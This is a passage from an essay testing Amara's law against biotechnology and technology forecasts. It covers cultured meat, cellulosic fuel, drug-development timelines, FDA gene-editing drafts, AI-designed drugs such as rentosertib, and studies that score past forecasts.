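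The count is biased. Dullaghan did not search systematically, and the predictions that had come due were mostly short-range, since one made in 2018 for 2035 could not yet have failed. In a reply quoted on the forum, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on S-curves, suggested that the count is also biased because people who think a technology is impossible rarely publish a date for it. Both biases make the field look more optimistic than it was, but they can't explain why hardly anyone in the collection who looked more than seven years ahead had correctly predicted sales.

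#### The market in 2026

By early 2026, seven companies had permission to sell cultured meat, and people could legally buy it in Singapore, the United States and Australia, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) from the Good Food Institute (GFI), a charity that promotes meat substitutes. The tanks at the largest plant, in Sydney, hold 35,000 litres in total.

Investors have mostly left cultivated meat. AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* puts investment at $989 million in 2021, $55 million in 2024 and $83 million in 2025. GFI, using different data, reports that investment fell in 2025, from $139 million to $74 million. Two of the best-funded companies, Believer Meats and Meatable, closed in December 2025. Upside Foods, the best-funded of all, shelved its plan for a large factory in Illinois and has bid $50 million for Believer's factory. *Upside Foods eyes factory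 of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats* (Harvey, 2026) reported the company's interest in June.

The Dutch company Mosa Meat says it has cut the cost of its beef 100,000-fold since Post's burger. Friedrich (2026), who founded GFI, cites this claim in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* and calculates that the beef now costs about €8 a pound. He blames the slump on slow regulators, bans in several US states and a shortage of money for factories, and argues that the science keeps improving. But Steven Finn, an investor in cultured seafood, told AgFunderNews that ordinary chicken costs about a dollar a pound to produce "on a good day". He thinks cultured meat makes more sense as a substitute for bluefin tuna, which is expensive and hard to farm.

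### Are these failures only waiting for their long run?

Sandberg called cultured meat a case of Amara's law, saying that the forecasters had made "a rate mistake, but perhaps not an eventual outcome mistake". He added that we will see, which is fair, but the law cannot be disproved if this defence has no deadline. The investment firm Lever VC, quoted by AgFunderNews, thinks it will take "many years if not decades" to know how the sector will fare.

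A reasonable date for judging cultured meat is 2038, 25 years after the first cultured burger. If it makes up less than 1% of the world's meat by then (1% would be nearly four million tonnes a year), it will not have followed the pattern. Price can be checked earlier, since most of the predictions in Dullaghan's collection that cultured meat will match the price of ordinary meat are for dates between 2024 and 2031.

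If cultured meat reached 1% of all meat, that would refute the claim that the technology had failed, but it would not show that people had underestimated it. In 2019 the consultancy A.T. Kearney predicted that cultured meat would make up 35% of all meat by 2040. For that forecast to prove too low, the industry would have to grow from almost nothing to well over 100 million tonnes a year by then.

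Cultured meat output could more easily exceed a gloomier forecast from 2022. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* reported that a small panel expected little output even by mid-century. Two reviewers, summarised in *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, argue that the panel's forecast was too pessimistic, partly because of a units error and the way the researchers averaged the answers. If the reviewers are right, the panel will have underestimated output after a decade of missed deadlines, while the enthusiasts' long-range forecasts from 2019 will still have been too high.

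The deadline Congress set for cellulosic biofuel has already passed. A generous extension would run to 2032, 25 years after the law. Output doubled between 2020 and 2024, from 506 million gallons to 1,013 million. It would have to double every two years after that to reach 16 billion gallons by 2032, and at the recent pace it would get there in about 2040. Much of the growth is in biogas, which depends on the amount of rotting waste available. If liquid cellulosic fuel is still a minor product in 2032, the defence that it needs more time should end. Even if output eventually reached 16 billion gallons, the 2007 target would not have been an underestimate.

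### What separates the fast technologies from the slow ones

Existing demand alone can't explain why insulin and modified soybeans fared differently from biotech fuel and meat. It helped that diabetics already bought insulin and farmers already bought seed and weedkiller, but drivers also already bought fuel and most people already ate meat.

Quantity and price explain more of it. By Genentech's figures, Lilly needed 56 million animals a year, which would have yielded about 2,400 pounds of insulin, or just over a tonne. Bacteria in tanks could replace those animals' glands by making about a tonne of a very valuable product, whereas replacing 1% of the world's meat with cells grown in tanks means making millions of tonnes of a cheap one. Cellulosic ethanol has the same problem, since drivers will not pay extra for a fuel that takes them no further. In a forecast that has held up better than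 most, *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) predicted that economic conditions and the supply of investment capital might well control what the technology could sell.

An older product can help or hurt the new one meant to replace it. Animal insulin gave Lilly a known dose, a known market and a weakness to improve on. A cultured-meat company has to beat the price of chicken, which has become cheaper to produce over the past 30 years. Modified soybeans avoided this competition because farmers could grow them with the same machinery and sell them to the same buyers as before.

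Regulation decided where modified crops spread, but it had less to do with the failures of cellulosic fuel and cultured meat than their supporters suggest. US law required fuel companies to buy cellulosic fuel if anyone could make it. US regulators cleared the first cultured chicken for sale in 2023, and three years later it is still a curiosity. Finn says that an approval alone no longer attracts investors, who want to see a product that sells.

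Public money worked best when the remaining obstacle was time. The US government gave Moderna $472 million as its final trial began in July 2020, according to a timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*, and ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer the same month. That let the companies build factories while they waited for trial results. Subsidies could also pay to build cellulosic ethanol factories, but could not make them cheap to run.

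Urgency and money are not enough if the biology is too hard. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Testing began in 1987. After four decades of public funding, no HIV vaccine has worked well enough to win approval.

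## How long do biotechnologies take to reach patients, and is the delay shrinking?

Heckler made her forecast when scientists had only just found the AIDS virus, but most successful drugs have decades of research behind them before anyone tests them in people. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, traced the research behind 138 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. They counted from the start of rapid research on each drug's target, the molecule in the body or in a microbe that the drug acts on. The drugs typically took about 28 years from then to reach their first trial and 36 to reach approval.

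### Dating a drug target by its papers

People can argue endlessly about which discovery led to a drug. McNamee and colleagues tried to avoid the argument by counting papers. For each target, they took the running total of papers in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, and fitted this curve to it:

log N = log L / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of papers by year t, L is the limit N approaches, r sets the pace, and t₀ is the midpoint. This is the logistic function again, but applied to the logarithm of the total, so the number of papers grows roughly exponentially in the middle of the curve. Growth speeds up most sharply at t₀ − 1.32/r, the technology's "initiation" point in the model, and slows down most sharply at t₀ + 1.32/r, its "established" point.

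Most of a field's papers are still to come when it reaches the "established" point. If a target will eventually have 10,000 papers, the formula puts initiation at about the 7th paper and the established point at about the 1,400th.

The curve fitted the research behind 102 of the 138 drugs. Another 17 had uncertain targets, and the papers on the remaining 19 followed some other pattern. For the 102, the median time from initiation to the established point was 25 years, and the FDA approved none of them before that point.

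Ivacaftor, the first drug to act on the faulty protein in cystic fibrosis, is a typical case. In the model, initiation falls in 1976, when geneticists were studying affected families to help locate the gene. They found it in 1989. The FDA approved ivacaftor in 2012, 36 years after initiation but only 23 years after the gene's discovery.

Other researchers measure from a recognised discovery and get shorter delays. Eder and colleagues, whom McNamee and colleagues cite for comparison, found a median of 22 years from discovery to approval for drugs that were first of their kind. The model's initiation came about 12 years before the discovery on average, which explains most of the difference. The shorter figure is more suitable for a forecaster who has just read about a breakthrough, because the early, obscure years are already over.

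Even so, these delays make the early forecasts for the genome project look far too optimistic. Of the 102 drugs, 91 had targets on which rapid research began before 1985. In 2000, Francis Collins predicted a transformation of medicine by 2015 to 2020. If rapid research on a new target began that year, a drug with the median delay would win approval in 2036.

Cancer drugs have taken longer still. McNamee and Ledley (2017), in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, applied the method to a separate set of anticancer drugs. Biological drugs, such as antibodies, and drugs designed around a target won approval an average of 44 years after initiation. The US government sharply increased spending on cancer research after 1971, but such drugs only began arriving in numbers in the late 1980s and 1990s. McNamee and Ledley attribute that gap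 to the normal time a technology takes to mature, not to wasted money.

#### How far to trust the model

McNamee and colleagues also found that drugs moved through trials faster if their targets were established before the trials began. The 73 drugs that met this condition took 8.5 years on average to win approval, and the 29 that didn't took 11.5 years.

The choice of sample may explain part of that difference. The typical target became established in about 2000, and every drug in the sample won approval between 2010 and 2014. A drug for such a target must have spent at least ten years in trials if it entered them before 2000, but could have spent only four if it entered later. A fairer comparison would follow all the drugs that entered trials in a given year, whenever they finished.

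The sample also contains only successful drugs, so, as McNamee and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that drugs fail more often when research on their targets is immature. It doesn't prove that mature research makes drugs possible, either. A promising drug attracts scientists to its target, so some of the papers may be a result of the drug's progress.

The dates are also less objective than they look. McNamee and colleagues tried several curves and chose one that fitted slightly worse than another because its initiation dates agreed more often with the milestones in experts' histories of each field. They also had decades of data when they fitted the curves. A forecaster in the middle of the growth phase would have trouble seeing when it would end, for the reasons Sandberg and colleagues gave about S-curves in general. McNamee and colleagues did not test whether the model can predict anything.

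### Investors who came too early

Monoclonal antibodies are the model's best success story. An antibody is a protein that the immune system uses to recognise an intruder, and a monoclonal antibody is one chosen antibody copied in bulk. In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein, in Cambridge, fused antibody-making mouse cells with cancer cells to get cultures that produced the same antibody indefinitely. But patients' immune systems often attacked the mouse proteins. Over the next two decades engineers replaced more and more of the mouse sequence with human sequence, until they could make fully human antibodies.

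The important monoclonal antibodies reached patients late. The FDA approved rituximab, for lymphoma, in 1997 and trastuzumab, for breast cancer, in 1998. According to McNamee and Ledley, the first products reached the market only after the technology was established, more than 20 years after it began, but muromonab, a mouse antibody against transplant rejection, came earlier. The FDA approved it in 1986, and its maker later withdrew it when better drugs appeared. By 2021 the FDA had approved 100 monoclonal antibodies, including some of the best-selling drugs in the world.

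Antibodies started slowly and then succeeded on a scale that gene therapy hasn't approached. Amara's law would lead us to expect this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't show that people underestimated antibodies. To show that, someone would have to compare forecasts made in the 1980s for the 2010s with the actual sales and number of patients treated.

By 2013, investors had put more than $4.3 billion into gene therapy companies, most of it while the companies' delivery methods were still in the model's nascent stage, before rapid growth. More mature methods attracted less money. Investors retreated after the leukaemia cases, just as better viruses were becoming usable, and this mismatch may have slowed the field. But immature technologies need funding to mature.

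McNamee and Ledley (2013), in *Translational Science by Public Biotechnology Companies in the IPO “Class of 2000”*, looked for the same mistake across the industry. They followed 46 companies that went public between October 1999 and September 2000, around the time of the White House announcement about the genome, and classified each by the maturity of its main technology.

| Technology in 2000 | Companies | Products in clinical development at flotation | Products approved by end of 2010 |
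|---|---|---|---|
| Established, such as monoclonal antibodies | 16 | 23 | 14 |
| Growing, such as gene therapy | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Nascent, such as genomics | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Investors valued the companies with nascent technologies at eight times the capital they had already raised, the highest multiple. Ten years later, those companies were worth on average about 0.7 times their value when they went public, compared with 1.2 times for the others.

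These figures offer some support for the first half of Amara's law, because a share price is a rough forecast of future success, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Biotechnology shares as a whole lost about 44% between their peak in March 2000 and the end of 2010, so the nascent companies did better than the sector. A company with nothing in trials in 2000 could also hardly have had a product approved by 2010, because trials and approval alone take a median of eight years.

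Of the 18 nascent companies, ten had dropped their technologies by 2010, five in favour of more mature products from elsewhere and five during a merger. Two of the companies that kept theirs went bankrupt. Genomics did become useful to some patients, but an investor who was right about the technology in 2000 could still have lost money by owning the wrong company.

### What became of 101 promising discoveries

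The publication model starts with approved drugs and works backwards. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) starts with the promises, which makes it a much better guide to how often a breakthrough leads anywhere. The researchers found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983, in six leading journals of basic science, that clearly stated that their findings promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. Then they checked what had become of each by October 2002:

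| Stage reached | Findings out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Widely used for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Those were forecasts of a kind, though without dates, and about twenty years later 96 of the 101 findings had produced no licensed treatment. More time would probably not have changed that for many of them, because a finding that hadn't led to a published study in people within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later. That makes 10 to 12 years a useful cutoff for deciding when the short run is over.

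Based on this count, a forecaster who hears about a single promising result should expect it to fail, even given twenty years. The count doesn't settle whether people overestimated the promising results as a group, because one very successful treatment could improve health enough to outweigh a hundred disappointments.

Findings moved into human testing about eight times as fast when an author worked in industry, though the true figure could be anywhere from three to 19 times. Companies may simply have been better at picking discoveries that were close to practical use.

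### Has the delay changed so far?

Past studies don't show a clear trend. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson measured the delay between key discoveries and the launch of 21 important drugs approved from 1965 to 1992. McNamee and her co-authors quote the result as 25 years in one of their 2017 papers and 19 in the other, presumably because the two figures are measured from different events. Eder and colleagues found a delay of 22 years for drugs approved from 1999 to 2013, which is slightly shorter than the first figure but longer than the second.

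The time drugs spend in clinical trials has changed little, even though over several decades the FDA introduced fast-track programmes and laboratories acquired gene sequencing, automated screening and much better computers. Drugs from 2010 to 2014 spent a median of eight years in trials, with a range of four to 20, which was in line with earlier reports.

### Reusing most of a treatment

A more recent reason for optimism is that some new treatments share most of their parts. A conventional drug is a new molecule, and its developer has to study it almost from scratch. With in vivo gene editing, a developer can often keep the same fat droplets and editing protein and change only the guide molecule. That reuse helped KJ Muldoon's doctors make his editor quickly. Flu vaccine manufacturers already work this way, changing the strains regularly without a new phase 3 trial each time.

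Approval rules were not designed for such treatments, and in 2026 the FDA issued a series of draft guidelines to adapt them. The first, in February, concerns therapies made for so few patients that nobody could run a randomised trial. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that under the FDA's "plausible mechanism" framework, a developer has to identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault, show that it is clearly connected to the disease, and aim the treatment directly at it. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Publishes Long-Awaited Draft Guidance on “Plausible Mechanism Framework”* (2026) says developers can replace the control group with good records of how the untreated disease progresses. That works best when the disease is severe and its course is predictable. If patients vary a great deal, or sometimes improve unaided,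 doctors can easily credit the treatment with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

The FDA released two more drafts in the spring and early summer. In one, it proposed standard methods for checking the safety of genome editing. In the other, it described how developers could reuse manufacturing, laboratory and clinical data from earlier gene-editing treatments instead of repeating the work.

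#### One licence for many mutations

The draft of 27 October goes furthest. Children with the same genetic disease often have different mutations, and until now each version of an editor might have needed its own application. MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* explains how a single licence could cover every version. The developer would define in advance which parts of the treatment may vary, such as the guide molecule, and within what limits. A new version within those limits would count as a manufacturing change, so the developer could support it with laboratory tests and existing clinical evidence instead of another trial. The developer would still have to check every combination of guide and editor for unintended edits, and get the FDA's prior approval to widen the limits.

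Analysts and the chief executive of Beam Therapeutics, the base-editing company, liked the "plug and play" flexibility. Part of the appeal is financial. A licence that covers many mutations makes the market for each disease larger, and Prime Medicine has already dropped a promising treatment because its market was small.

FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026) should shorten the wait for the second and third versions of a treatment more than for the first, which still needs trials and a full application. The document is a nonbinding draft whose comment period closed on 27 November, and it doesn't settle how developers should design those trials. It also applies only to known mutations in a single gene, so it won't help most people with heart disease or Alzheimer's. If the plan works, a licensed treatment should gain new versions within months.

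A drawback of faster approval is that some rare harms will appear only after approval. Each version will have only a few patients, so researchers will have to pool results across versions to notice a harm like the liver damage in the nex-z trial.

### AI and the fifty-year decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the boldest claim that the delay will shrink. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. The 5 to 10 years begin only when there is "powerful AI", meaning roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so the deadline depends on when one expects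 that to happen.

Amodei's ratio implies that biology would move five to twenty times as fast as it otherwise would. He acknowledged obstacles including poor data, slow experiments, clinical trials and the complexity of living things. He and McCarty disagree more about how far intelligence can get round the obstacles than about what they are.

McCarty gives examples of slow steps that better reasoning doesn't remove. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. One laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket had been ruining its experiment. AI has improved greatly since McCarty wrote, and it may be able to choose better experiments and so need fewer, but the cells will still divide at the same speed.

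#### Rentosertib from target to phase 3

Rentosertib is the clearest test so far. It is a pill from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people two to four years after diagnosis. The company used AI to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The timeline below combines the company's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), with earlier dates from the company and from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

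| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | AI identifies the target |
| About mid-2021 | Company has a molecule to develop |
| About mid-2022 | First safety tests in people finished |
| 2023 | Phase 2 trials begin |
| September 2026 | First patient treated in phase 3 |
| November 2028 | Last patient enrols (planned) |
| December 2029 | First results (planned) |
| September 2030 | FDA approval (hoped for) |

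Rentosertib took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule, a step that often takes several years. After that the pace was ordinary. Getting from the first safety tests to phase 3 took about four years, although the phase 2 trial in between treated just 71 patients for 12 weeks. If everything goes to plan, the drug will have spent between eight and nine years in human testing and review. The median for the drugs of 2010 to 2014, none of them designed by today's AI, was eight years.

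Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI helps a great deal up to the choice of a molecule, but afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The phase 3 trial needs 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics, and each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year. Recruitment accounts for 26 of the 48 months between the first dose and the hoped-for approval in September 2030. Trial delays usually happen during recruitment, so that date is probably optimistic.

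The drug may not work, either. In the phase 2 group that did best, patients' lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks. This is encouraging because lung capacity normally falls in this disease, but the group had only 18 people, and 12 weeks is a short time.

#### Better drugs and faster trials

Amodei's best reply is that weak drugs cause much of the delay, because the smaller a drug's effect, the larger the trial needed to detect it. Gene editing supports him, since the phase 3 trial of lonvo-z needed only 80 patients. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that this conflates a trial's chance of success, which depends on the quality of the drug, with its speed, which depends on how people organise it. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and most AI work in biology is meant to raise that figure.

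Raising it would help patients even if no trial got any faster. Suppose that one new drug for a disease enters trials each year, that each has the same independent chance of success, and that a successful drug takes eight years to reach approval. The average wait for the first approved drug is then:

| Chance of success | Years from first trial to approval | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 17 years |
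| 20% | 8 | 12 years |
| 10% | 4 | 13 years |
| 20% | 4 | 8 years |
| 100% | 8 | 8 years |

Doubling the success rate saves slightly more time than halving the length of the trials. Even if every drug succeeded, development would still take eight years, so progress as fast as Amodei predicts also requires faster trials. Nobody yet knows how much AI improves the odds of success in the final stage of trials. Insilico calls its phase 3 trial the first for a drug created with generative AI.

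AI could make a larger difference before trials begin. McNamee and colleagues estimate that research before the first trial takes three to four times as long as the trials themselves. AI could shorten this stage if it can find good targets in existing data. Rentosertib is interesting here because the company picked a target that drug developers had largely ignored. One success would not prove that AI shortens this stage, but a series of approved drugs against little-studied targets would break the pattern that McNamee and colleagues found.

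Today's approvals can't show whether the delay is shrinking, because work on those drugs began years ago. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* describes enthusiasts who held up a cancer vaccine as a discovery made with AI. The vaccine's first trials began in September 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and the laboratory work came earlier. For the same reason, a lack of AI-designed drugs in pharmacies in 2026 is weak evidence about what the AI of 2026 can do.

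### Which steps have become faster

| Step | Evidence | Faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a disease well enough to choose a target | Median of 25 years to the established point | Possibly, with AI; no approved drug shows it yet |
| Designing a molecule | 9 to 18 months at Insilico | Yes |
| Designing an editor for a known mutation | Six months for KJ | Yes, for the liver |
| Adapting an approved editor to a new mutation | FDA draft of October 2026 | Probably, if the FDA adopts it |
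| Testing in people | Median of eight years; similar for rentosertib | No, except for very rare diseases and emergencies |
| Manufacturing, payment and hospital capacity | About 200 people treated with Casgevy in nearly three years | No |

The covid vaccines show that trials can go much faster. With enough money and organisation, overlapping trial phases and advance orders could be used for other diseases too. But widespread infection during the pandemic also shortened the vaccine trials, and trials for a slow disease like pulmonary fibrosis have no similar advantage.

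The last row matters most for adoption. A licence that covers fifty mutations would be of little use to a child whose insurer won't pay or whose hospital can't give the treatment. MichBio lists affordability, reimbursement and capacity among the factors that will decide whether the FDA's plan reaches patients. AI may help with some of the paperwork and factory planning, but it can't by itself make a health service buy a $2 million treatment.

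Anyone scoring Amodei's forecast therefore has to decide first which of the four measures it refers to. Five to ten years could be enough to see a fivefold acceleration in technical capability, but it leaves very little time to see one in approved products. If trials keep taking eight years, a drug that enters them in the third year of the period will be approved in the eleventh, after even the longer deadline.

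## What do large studies of technology forecasts show?

It is too early to score Amodei's forecast, but several researchers have scored large samples of older forecasts. Most of them measured how often the forecasts were right, while Amara's law is about whether the wrong ones predicted too much or too little.

### Events that came early and events that came late

The closest thing to a direct test of Amara's Law is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from a consultancy. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and two NASA studies of the future of space technology. The team could determine the outcomes of 435 of these forecasts.

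Mullins measured each date error in years, with a minus sign for events that came earlier than forecast. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, whereas most of the errors should be negative if people underestimate technology in the long run.

This is evidence against the second half of the law, and it would probably be stronger evidence if the date errors could include events that never happened.

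The result has limits, though, because technology was only one of six subjects, along with the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. The even split also covers all horizons from ten years upwards, so it could combine forecasts that were too hopeful at ten years with others too gloomy at thirty. And because the sample has no forecasts under ten years, it can't be used to test the law's claim about the short run.

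#### Accuracy at different horizons

Mullins also scored each forecast as right or wrong. A forecast counted as right if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a twenty-year forecast by six.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, had earlier applied the same rule to technology forecasts alone in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Of the nine forecast features they tested, only the method and the horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, about 38% of the forecasts for one to ten years ahead were right, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more. The long forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them more years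 of error.

Mullins found no such decline between ten years and more than twenty. The two results are compatible, because Mullins had no short forecasts and many of the long ones were about subjects that change slowly, such as population. Open Philanthropy scored 743 predictions that its staff had made about their own grants, and it also found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon. But the staff chose what to predict, and they may have made long-range predictions only when they felt fairly sure of the answer.

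Falling accuracy would not support Amara's law anyway. A forecaster who is right 14% of the time could be missing in either direction.

In a larger version of the technology study, analysts collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Experts were best at predicting which events would eventually happen, while forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate about timing. Gene therapy's early supporters were similarly right that it would one day treat inherited diseases and leukaemia, but wrong about the decade.

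### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology for 2020. The forecasts came from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a thriller. Ten senior Army scientists scored them, giving partial credit where a technology had partly arrived. The average score was 0.76, which Kott and Perconti took as evidence that people can forecast technology quite well 20 to 30 years ahead.

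Much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 76% and Fye and colleagues' 14% could come from how they scored the forecasts. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as right if the technology existed by the deadline, however early it had arrived. The table applies the different scoring rules to an imaginary forecast made in 1990 for 2020.

| Technology arrives | Within 30% of the horizon | Exists by the deadline | Date error |
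|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Wrong | Right | −15 years |
| 2015 | Right | Right | −5 years |
| 2025 | Right | Wrong | +5 years |
| 2035 | Wrong | Wrong | +15 years |
| Never | Wrong | Wrong | None |

Only the last column can show the direction of errors. Under the deadline rule, a forecaster who predicted that every technology would arrive 15 years later than it did would get a perfect score. The 76% is evidence against gross overoptimism at long horizons, but it can't show whether the forecasts were too low.

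Kott and Perconti also set a fairly low bar for success, counting a technology once a prototype had passed its tests, whether or not any army had bought it. An equivalent rule for medicine would count a gene therapy as soon as it worked in trials, even if almost nobody ever received it. Of the four measures, this rule tests technical capability, on which biotechnology forecasts have also done best.

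When a source said that something might be possible if research went well, they rewrote it as a flat prediction, which was hard on the forecasters.

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of technology. Forecasts about sensing, communications, command and electronic warfare had an average accuracy of 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti left out biological warfare, so their sample contains almost nothing about biology.

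### Medicine in the thirty-year forecasts

The best-known long-range list of forecasts does cover medicine. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight technologists and futurists to rate each forecast, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?"

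The judges rated about 45% as accurate. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright divided the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communication were right, but at most 50% were right in every other field, including the two relevant here, "Health and Humans" and "Biotechnology and Agriculture". Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were medical predictions of human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The futurist Andy Hines rescored the list and got a similar result, finding that 49% of the innovations clearly existed by 2000 and another 25% were close.

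Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45% of their forecasts to come true. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Because some of the ideas were so radical, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant that so many would come true. He finds a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener gave even odds, give or take a factor of five, or a chance of about 17% to 83%. The innovations on the main list must therefore have seemed more than 83% likely. On that reading, the forecasts were far too optimistic at 33 years, when Amara's law says they should have been too pessimistic.

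Kahn and Wiener also said that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so Muehlhauser's reading may be harsh. A list of yes-or-no events hides some underestimates. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the four best-rated forecasts, but it would have been just as correct if businesses had ended up with a tenth as many computers. If Kahn and Wiener had predicted a number, it might well have been too low.

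Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its falling costs and rising capabilities were already visible in 1967, but there was no comparable trend for cures.

A smaller study covered only mental health care. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments over the next thirty years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that the forecasters were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill. But we can't tell from the total whether their five mistakes were developments they wrongly expected or ones they wrongly ruled out.

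Other medical forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asks whether that meant one universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several germs, or widespread vaccination against the most important ones. The forecast came true if it meant widespread vaccination, but a universal vaccine is still far off.

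### Extending a cost curve

A forecaster can avoid wishful thinking by simply extending a trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, from transistors to polystyrene. At each point in a technology's history, they calculated the average yearly change in the logarithm of its cost over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

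The errors grew with the horizon much as their model said they should. If h is the horizon and m is the number of past years behind the estimate, the average squared error in the simplest version of the model is proportional to

h + h²/m

The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time, and the second comes from misjudging the slope of the trend. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 at one year and 100 at twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of these values, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. Large errors at twenty years can therefore occur even when forecasters are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic.

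Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in the first 11 years of the forecasts. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trends had predicted, whereas Amara's law says that people underestimate long-run progress.

The evidence at those horizons is limited. Only nine of the 53 cost records are long enough for a 20-year forecast, and nearly half of the forecasts at that horizon are about American milk. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

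#### The forecasts for DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing is the only biotechnology in the sample. Its cost fell faster and more erratically than that of any other technology studied, by an average of 57% a year. But the record covers only 13 years, so it yields just 28 forecasts, none for more than seven years ahead.

Extrapolating such a trend can mislead. At that average rate, the $1,500 genome of late 2015 would have cost about $6 by May 2022, but according to NHGRI it cost about $500.

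The follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, covered 51 products but left out DNA sequencing because there were no production figures for it. Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates it to total production, gave nearly the same forecasts because total production of most of the products doubled at roughly regular intervals. For solar panels, both imply that costs fall by about 11% a year. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but its forecasts used the actual figures for future production, which no forecaster would have.

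#### Trends and experts

These findings do not refute Amara's law for human judgement, because extending a trend and asking an expert are different forecasting methods that can err in opposite directions. In sequencing, Collins's early forecast of a $1,000 genome by 2030 was too pessimistic, while extending the cost curve from 2015 gave a forecast that was too optimistic.

Experts were too hopeful about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They recommend using trends alongside expert opinion.

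People also overestimate effects when there is no long wait. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts made between 2020 and 2024 about the results of social science research. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the programmes studied, although they were fairly good at predicting which programmes would have larger effects. This resembles the first half of Amara's law, but the forecasters were too optimistic about the size of the effects, not about how soon they would arrive.

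### How often the hype cycle happens

Gartner publishes a new hype cycle chart for emerging technologies every year. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, checked two decades of these charts against what happened later, in an article republished as Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Icon Ventures said the predictions had held up "not that well". Many of the technologies died, and others made progress while nobody was paying attention, according to a summary of Mullany's conclusions in *Worth Reading* (2020). Some major technologies escaped notice even as they became mainstream.

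The charts also make the pattern look more regular than it is. The writer David Gerard points out that some technologies vanish from later editions. Someone who saw only the latest chart would not know about them. Gerard also notes that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, on the upward slope after the trough, without ever having been at the peak.

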